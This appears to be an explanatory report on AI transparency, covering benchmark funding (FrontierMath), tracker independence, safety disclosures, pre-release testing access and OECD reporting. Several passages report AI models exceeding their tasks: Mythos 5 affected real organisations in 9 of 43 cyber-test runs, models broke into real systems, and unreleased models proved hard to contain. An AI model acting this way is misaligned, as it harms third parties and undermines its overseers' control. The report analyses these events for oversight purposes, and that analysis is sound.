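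The 2025 scores fit this pattern. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, but only four published tests of its risks when they released it. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which would help readers judge whether the model had been trained on the answers. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, the developers of the models that probably took the most compute also disclosed the least about it. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the nine points for compute, and Google and xAI earned one each.

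A company that doesn't disclose a result isn't necessarily hiding a bad one. It may not have measured it, or may lack the staff to write it up. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy. Commercial incentives can also favour disclosure. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, probably because business customers want to know what they are buying. But whatever the reasons for the gaps in disclosure, an average will be biased if they are concentrated among the largest developers.

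### The reasons for secrecy

Competition is the most common reason companies give for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it withheld proprietary information to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information on 33 indicators, and Google on 30.

Google gave more specific reasons for some of its answers. It said that attackers who knew where its training data came from could plant harmful material there. Google also argued that compute figures, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could help rivals work out its methods and attackers find weaknesses. For environmental impact, it cited the lack of standard reporting methods.

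The argument about combining figures is plausible, but it better supports withholding some figures than withholding all of them. The environmental argument is weaker, because in 2025 Google published its own measurement of electricity use per prompt without waiting for a standard. On security, eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues think disclosing that level of detail weakens security little, if at all.

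Wan and colleagues also cite litigation as a reason companies keep their training data secret. Copyright holders have sued several developers, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case. A detailed list of sources could give future plaintiffs evidence, so a company at risk of such suits seems to have little reason to publish one voluntarily.

### The case for regulation

The researchers argue that governments should consider intervening where disclosure has stayed poor and the market is unlikely to improve it. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) had already found that no developer disclosed much about its model's effects on society. Disclosure about training data has been weak in all three editions of the index. The researchers also cite the wide range of scores as evidence that companies can choose how much to disclose. IBM earned all 34 points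 for disclosing what goes into a model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

IBM's example shows that full disclosure is possible, but a company competing to build the most capable model may have more to lose from it. A legal requirement would partly address this problem because it would also bind the company's rivals. It would not remove the security concerns. Confidential reports to a regulator could address those, but an international assessment would still lack the information.

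The EU's AI Act already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues matched their indicators to the EU's template for these summaries and expect the law to raise scores from the 2026 edition. The 2025 scores can't show whether such rules work. Companies that had at least partly signed the EU's code of practice averaged 11 points more than the others, but the gap shrinks to four points without IBM. The code also came out midway through the work on the 2025 edition.

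Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, also helped write the code, so future editions will partly measure the success of his own work. Stanford's centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, the top scorer. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties, and Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes all 13 company reports, so outsiders can check the scoring.

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. The researchers changed how they gathered information in 2024 and revised the indicators in 2025, so no two editions have used the same indicators and the same method. If the next edition keeps the 2025 indicators and method and scores the same companies, it will be the first that can be compared directly with the previous edition.

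## FrontierMath and the independence of trackers

Stanford's transparency researchers have partnerships with two of the companies they score. Epoch AI has a closer tie to OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI runs this mathematics test on models from OpenAI and its rivals. The public did not know who had paid for the test when Epoch AI announced it in November 2024.

### What the test contains

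FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written by mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Only twelve of the 338 problems are public, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the problems.

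The model can run computer code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer. This allows automatic marking, but a correct answer earns the point however the model reached it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

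### Who knew about OpenAI's role

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, describes its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problem statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

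Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a record score on the test. That day Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but it did not yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

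The access became public in January, after a complaint titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the forum LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed under confidentiality agreements, with instructions not to discuss the problems by email. Many seem to have assumed that only Epoch AI would hold the answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake. Its staff had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and had not said which one.

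Besiroglu blamed part of this on the contract, which barred Epoch AI from revealing the funder or its access. But as Epoch AI acknowledged in its statement, the contract did not stop staff from telling every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company, so Epoch AI was itself responsible for not doing so.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It has kept that promise for FrontierMath. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still stated, above the description of the method, that OpenAI had funded the test and had exclusive access to part of it.

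### What the held-back problems can detect

OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to Besiroglu. Critics on LessWrong worried more that OpenAI could run the test on successive experimental models and keep the methods that scored best. Other AI companies could not do this because they don't have the problems.

The held-back set is a way to check whether a model has learned the solutions that OpenAI holds, since such a model should do better on those problems than on ones whose solutions it has never seen. This check did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score. Besiroglu's first reply gave the impression that it did, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the staff were still developing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Glazer believed OpenAI's figure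 was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until the set was ready.

Epoch AI has since published a comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where Epoch AI holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The gap in Tiers 1 to 3 is in the direction a leak would produce, and the gap in Tier 4 is in the opposite direction. According to Epoch AI, neither is statistically significant. That is reassuring, but the sets are small. When a model solves about half the problems, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 15 points between groups of 237 and 53 problems, so a leak that added 10 points to OpenAI's score could go unnoticed.

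Comparing models from different companies would make the check more informative. If the held-back problems are simply harder, models from Anthropic and Google should also do worse on them. A gap that appeared only in OpenAI's models would be suspicious.

The check is also limited because OpenAI has the statements of the held-back problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and could work out the answers itself. For Tier 4, Epoch AI holds back the statements too. The check could also miss OpenAI using the problems to choose between research methods, since a method that improved mathematical ability in general would raise both scores and leave no gap between them.

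### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%

In December 2024 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while every model then available scored under 2%. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released in April 2025 and measured about 10%.

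The two figures describe different models. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released version for cost and speed, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Epoch AI's staff also suggested that OpenAI had used more computing power and better supporting software. The problem set had also grown from 180 problems to 290, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. But the new problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, and 10% of 290 is 29. If the larger set included the smaller one, the released model solved fewer problems even though it was tested on more.

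Computing power probably explains much of the rest. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the December version scored 76% on a different reasoning test with limited computing power and 88% without the limit. OpenAI's December results for FrontierMath also included a lower figure, close to what Epoch AI later found.

The smaller model o3-mini shows the same pattern. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems with a Python tool and called the numbers provisional. Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance from the model.

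A reader who took 25% as a measure of the o3 that customers could use would therefore have badly overestimated its ability. The gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the solutions, because a model that had memorised them should have scored well without so much computing power, and o3 did not.

Gaps this large also seem to be unusual. Epoch AI compared developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, with its measurements and found that most agreed closely. One exception was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI measured 55%, probably because the two used different settings. Changing only the supporting software can move GPT-5's score on a coding test by up to 11 points, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A chart that mixes developers' scores with a tracker's can therefore show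 progress, or a lead, that comes only from differences in settings.

Scores that a developer publishes for its rivals need even more care. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, it first gave a score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, lowered it to 78% about three hours later, and raised it to 83% by the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) documented the changes. OpenAI said adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal, but these changes came after publication.

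### The rise from 19% to 88%

The United Nations panel credits Epoch AI for its FrontierMath figures, 19% in January 2025 and 88% in 2026. The panel does not mention in the chart's caption or the text beside it that OpenAI paid for the test or has most of the solutions, although Epoch AI discloses both. On the next page, the panel describes keeping test questions private as a way to stop models from memorising the answers. OpenAI has most of FrontierMath and is one of the companies ranked on it, but a reader would naturally assume that the test is private in this sense.

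The funding casts little doubt on the trend. The panel also reports that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which uses new problems every year. The funding would matter more if the panel claimed that OpenAI leads its rivals, but it makes no such claim here and doesn't name the model that scored 88%.

Errors in the test are a bigger problem for the two figures. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a second version after correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42% of the original 350. The corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements.

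If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong. The first version had fatal errors in about a third of its problems, so even a perfect model would probably have scored well below 88% on it, and that figure very likely comes from the second version. If the 19% came from the first version, part of the rise is due only to the correction of the test. But Epoch AI also retested a selection of older models, and 19% is well above the 11% it had originally measured for o3-mini, which OpenAI released in late January 2025. Both figures may therefore come from the corrected test, but readers can't tell because the panel doesn't give the version.

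OpenAI is also connected to the correction. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a 2026 data audit of FrontierMath among Epoch's projects with OpenAI. The other developers' scores also rose, so there is no sign that the audit favoured OpenAI.

### Money, access and data

Trackers can depend on AI companies for money, data and access to models. Each needs to be considered separately, because a tracker can be independent of companies for one and depend heavily on them for another.

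| Tracker | Money | Access | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly one foundation, plus contracts with AI companies | Some models before release | Company disclosures, and test problems that OpenAI owns |
| AI Index | Google and OpenAI among the funders | Needs little | Mostly from other organisations |
| METR | Donations, none from AI companies | Some unreleased models, and free use of others | Its own tests, plus confidential company material |

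Epoch AI's largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its listed grants to Epoch AI since 2022 total about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026, and make up about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. Epoch AI also lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but without amounts, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its income comes from the companies it tracks. Epoch AI would probably survive losing OpenAI's business far more easily than losing Coefficient Giving's support.

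Before taking on a project, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It has committed to disclosing sponsorship and data agreements with industry. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that they would gain value when its work matters most. These holdings are awkward for an organisation whose estimates of chip sales interest investors. Epoch AI discloses that it makes these investments but not how large they are.

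The AI Index calls itself independent, but its funders for 2026 include Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, according to Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a secondary source. *Stanford's big AI report is out. Here are the most important takeaways* (2026) also names Google and OpenAI as supporters. The steering committee includes employees of Anthropic and Google, which the Index covers, and another member, Vipin Kumar, sits on the UN panel, which cites the Index. Stanford HAI's introduction to the 2026 edition lists the members' employers but doesn't explain how the committee handles conflicts of interest.

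METR has the strictest funding rules. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. Its policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. However, METR acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Its staff use them for engineering as well as for tests, which saves METR money.

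Companies that give METR access get some control over what it can publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see confidential evidence for its first report on the risks of AI agents inside companies. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence appeared, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes rules under which staff sort information into six levels of secrecy. The rules cover METR's relationships with companies and its funding as well as the models.

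Dependence on data is the easiest kind to overlook because it need not involve payment. Because OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems, another tracker can't repeat Epoch AI's test without OpenAI's permission. The AI Index takes data from Quid, an analytics company also listed among the Index's funders. The trackers also supply one another. Epoch AI has worked on a joint report with the AI Index and on a software test for METR. Jean-Stanislas Denain, whom the 2026 AI Index thanks for providing Epoch AI's data, is now on METR's staff list.

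### Could trackers do without these ties?

The critics on LessWrong mostly did not accuse Epoch AI's staff of dishonesty about results. One argued that good intentions only delay the effect of bad incentives. A tracker that hopes for another contract with a company, or for early access to its next model, has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders would not see any results it chose not to publish.

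Epoch AI replies that a test of this quality takes a lot of money and expertise. It approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, which also contributed technical knowledge. But a foundation could probably have paid for the test. A commenter on LessWrong roughly guessed that FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million, which is between a tenth and a half of the grant Epoch AI had received from its main funder in April 2024. METR has also shown that a tracker can test leading models without taking the companies' money. The need for funding explains why Epoch AI accepted a sponsor, but it does not justify a contract that kept the sponsor's name secret.

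The argument is much stronger for access. Anyone can pay to use a released model, so a tracker with enough donations could turn down free tokens. But donations can't buy access to unreleased models, which outsiders know least about. Unless a law requires companies to provide that access, a tracker has to accept their terms or leave unreleased models out of its work.

There is one piece of evidence on whether a tracker loses access after publishing an unwelcome result. In April 2025, Epoch AI published a score for o3 that was less than half of OpenAI's headline figure. OpenAI later let Epoch AI test GPT-5.4 before release and gave it more work. But OpenAI may have tolerated the result because its own December figures had included a similar score, so the episode is weak evidence of how a company would react to a finding it disputed.

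## Safety test results and outside testers' access to models

Outside testers can assess a model's mathematical ability more easily than its safety, because some of the most informative safety tests require a model that is unreleased or has its safeguards switched off. Most published safety results therefore come from developers, and many of the rest come from outside testers who needed a developer's permission.

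### How a safety result reaches the public

The developer chooses the tests, runs them, judges the results and publishes a system card. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields and is available only to vetted users.

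Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic reports that METR's outside tests on the automation of AI research agreed with the company's own assessment. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

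A company deserves some credit for reporting bad news about its own product. But "low" has no number attached, and Anthropic both writes and changes the thresholds that it judges its models against. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If a stocktake recorded only whether each new model had crossed a threshold, readers could mistake a new definition for a change in risk.

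### What a system card leaves out

Readers can't tell whether a developer that publishes ten good results ran ten tests or thirty. The developer also decides which version of the model to test, how many attempts to allow and what to publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, reports that some headline results in the card for these earlier models depend on Anthropic's in-house test systems, large computing budgets or set-ups that customers can't use. Outsiders can't repeat those tests. Simula adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

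Researchers for the AI Agent Index examined 30 AI agents and found that only four had their own system card. An agent may run on a model that has a card, but that card doesn't cover the tools and permissions the agent's developer added. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results and 23 gave no data from outside testing.

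Outside testers can find behaviour that the developer missed. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because the safeguards were off, that rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic published its own analysis in October alongside an independent report from AISI, so readers can compare two accounts of the same evidence.

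### Late and missing results

Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 after a significant delay in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. British lawmakers objected because Google had publicly committed to releasing these documents. People were already using the model before the documents came out. An assessment with a fixed cutoff date could also record a delayed result as missing in one edition and published in the next, even though the company's testing had not changed.

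SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also tracks data centres, checked when Chinese developers published safety results. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model. Reuters published the counts, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises them. The second and third rows of the table are calculated from these counts by subtraction.

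| What the companies published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A matching result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A matching result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The 3.6% figure is the share of releases with published results. The share tested could be higher, because companies may have run tests and kept them private. The count also seems to give minor variants the same weight as flagship models. It goes back to 2021, before system cards were common anywhere, so a recent improvement would barely change the total. An assessment would need figures by year to say whether Chinese developers are becoming more open, and the same count for American releases to say how far they trail American developers.

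Secrecy about tests also matters less when outsiders can download a model and test it without the developer's permission, as they can with many Chinese models. They can't do that with a closed model from any country before its release.

### Mythos 5.1 and the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up AISI in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023, which makes its results especially useful to an international assessment. In April 2026, AISI reported that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

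Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in the UK that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

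Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. It wrote in its announcement that only some US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to extend this to others, as quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). A likely reason emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them, as summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

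That account is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's Astra before the model's release on 3 September. Perhaps US officials had already finished with Astra, or the policy was newer than the official suggested. The number of refusals is also unclear. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two by Anthropic within a month, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1, so Kelly may have counted one refusal twice.

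AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic, said that AISI still worked closely with the company, and pointed to the test of Astra, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to models. He was "very confident" about the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, because Britain relies on foreign technology (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

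AISI could have tested Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but Fable's safeguards block many of the requests in a cyber test, so a low score could mean either a weak model or an effective filter. METR's findings in the system card were about automated AI research and didn't replace AISI's cyber tests. An assessment that used AISI's series would therefore have had no comparable result for Anthropic's strongest released model when it launched.

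The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A legal duty would stop a company from opting out for its own reasons. It would have helped less here if the US government was holding the model back, since a British law can't easily override a White House request to an American company.

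### The study behind NPR's report

In July 2026 NPR's Illinois station carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a radio interview with Axios correspondent Ina Fried about the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios ran an article on the same index that day. Both outlets were therefore reporting the claim from a single study, by a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

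The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, using their own choice of weights, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

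Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, a narrower finding about commitments than the headline suggests. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A pledge with that condition commits a company to much less, though the company can reasonably argue that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. At the same time, the Future of Life Institute found that these four companies and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, which set out how they manage dangerous capabilities.

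An assessment can rely more on the finding about pledges than on the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. The grades depend on the panel's judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are known for their concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns don't make their grades wrong, but readers can't see whether the panel agreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

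Companies that answered the survey also seem to get better grades. The five that answered averaged 1.83 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and the four that did not averaged 0.58. This may be because more open companies are safer, but taking part in the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which measures the company's opinion more than its safety practice.

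Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safeguards they need and whose weights outsiders can examine. This is a fair point about testing after release, but open weights don't show what Mistral tested before release, which is part of what the index tries to measure.

### Models that stay inside the company

Indicators based on released models miss internal models such as Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic's staff use the model heavily for coding and generating data, and the company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos.

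The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the preview of Mythos scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. An assessment that tracked only the models available outside the company would have recorded a fall of 4.5 points, while the best internal score rose by 8 points. The scores are public because Anthropic chose to publish them, but they were not current, since its report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July.

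By November the gap had apparently grown. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

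Anonymous sources can't supply an indicator, and Mills gives no score or date that would show how far the public models trail the unreleased ones. But those sources aren't the only evidence of a gap, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the companies do stop releasing their strongest models, a chart of the best public scores would level off, and policymakers could mistake this for a slowdown in AI.

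Outsiders learn little about the safety of internal use either. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely. At Anthropic, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of this from Anthropic's risk report, four months after the gap ended.

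Even full disclosure would leave gaps, because developers are also losing the ability to measure their models. Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements, which made it less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to have auditors check developers' claims about loss of control, meaning AI systems that undermine or escape human authority. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that an auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way of testing it, and that this field has neither. Developers' claims about loss of control are too vague to confirm or refute. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training made a model safer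 or only taught it to do well on the tests.

She concludes that the field needs much more evidence before it needs verification. Companies should produce and publish much more evidence themselves, and outside investigators can help by studying open questions as scientists would and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She expects publication to help in three ways. Companies could copy safety methods that work for a rival, which they rarely learn about privately because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists with no stake in faster development could help set standards. Readers could judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

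The argument for confidential access is that a company would probably show an outsider much less if everything had to be published. Anthropic removes passages from its public risk reports if they would make misuse easier, or if they would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* states that METR saw all the removed text and that Anthropic asked METR whether the removals were appropriate. For a later review, METR had five removed passages, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

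Confidential access has also exposed a mistake, without any need to make transcripts public. In July 2026, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

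Confidential access is enough when the question has a definite answer. An auditor with the right logs could establish whether the biological weapons filters were running on contractor chats, and readers would lose little by not seeing the logs. Confidential access is a poor substitute for publication when experts could disagree about the same evidence, as they could about whether a model was deceiving its testers. Readers of a private verdict would then learn mainly what one investigator thinks. Cotra's argument is strong for such questions, which include most questions about loss of control, but weaker for simple compliance checks.

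Her proposal has drawbacks that she only partly addresses. Developers might admit fewer investigators, and published test questions can end up in training data, which would make later scores less meaningful. She accepts that some removals are necessary and that METR falls short of her standard. When METR investigated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. Other researchers can dispute METR's reading of the evidence in that report but can't rerun the analysis.

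An international assessment can use only published material, so it would gain more from Cotra's approach than a regulator with its own access would. Where evidence has to stay private, METR's practice of trying to mark each conclusion that rests on non-public material is a workable second best. An assessment could include those marks in its own text so readers can see which safety findings only the company and its chosen reviewers can check.

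## Company reports and incident counts at the OECD and with regulators

An assessment can also get information from governments about how companies manage risk and how often AI causes harm. The OECD collects companies' written answers about risk management and counts AI incidents reported in the news. The EU and California require developers to report serious incidents to a regulator, which keeps most of the details confidential.

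### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when Japan hosted its summit. That December its members adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying risks and reporting publicly. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply the code, according to a summary by the UK government (2024). The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and opened it to companies in February 2025.

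In the first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, companies answered 39 questions in seven sections, on topics ranging from testing and information security to the labelling of AI-generated content. Only one was a yes-or-no question, and companies could answer the other 38 at any length.

The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that its staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it answered every question and that its links work. According to a notice above the published reports, the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. Companies themselves attest that their reports are accurate. The pilot rules allow the OECD to delist an organisation that gave false information or acted against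 its own report, but somebody outside the OECD would probably have to notice the problem first.

### Who has reported

The OECD's list had 25 reports from 2025 and, by 30 November, 35 from 2026.

| Based in | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

Participation grew by 40%, but not among the companies that matter most to an assessment of frontier AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again, and an unnamed American entry is probably Google's. Most of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year. The new French participants include RATP, the Paris transport operator. A Korean preparatory school reported in both years.

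Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek appear in neither round. DeepSeek was not eligible, because organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation, and China meets none of these conditions. Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank were among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to use the new version (OECD, 2026). Six months later, none of the three had a 2026 report on the list, and nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had not returned.

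### Answers that can and can't be compared

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers "yes", with no further detail, to the question of whether the organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. OpenAI and Google gave the same answer in their reports. An assessment could compare these answers, but the comparison would reveal very little, since a company that read one incident report a year could also truthfully answer yes.

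The answers to an earlier question in the same section, on how companies find risks and incidents, have the opposite problem. Google wrote that it has "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities", but readers cannot tell whether these are more mature than other companies'. Anthropic answered by naming three sections of its own website, and did much the same for most of the questionnaire. Because Anthropic can revise those pages, a reader in 2027 may be unable to find out what the company reported in April 2025.

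OpenAI reported working with more than 100 external testers before releasing GPT-4o. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. Google described its testing teams but didn't say how many people were on them, so an assessment can't compare the two companies on team size.

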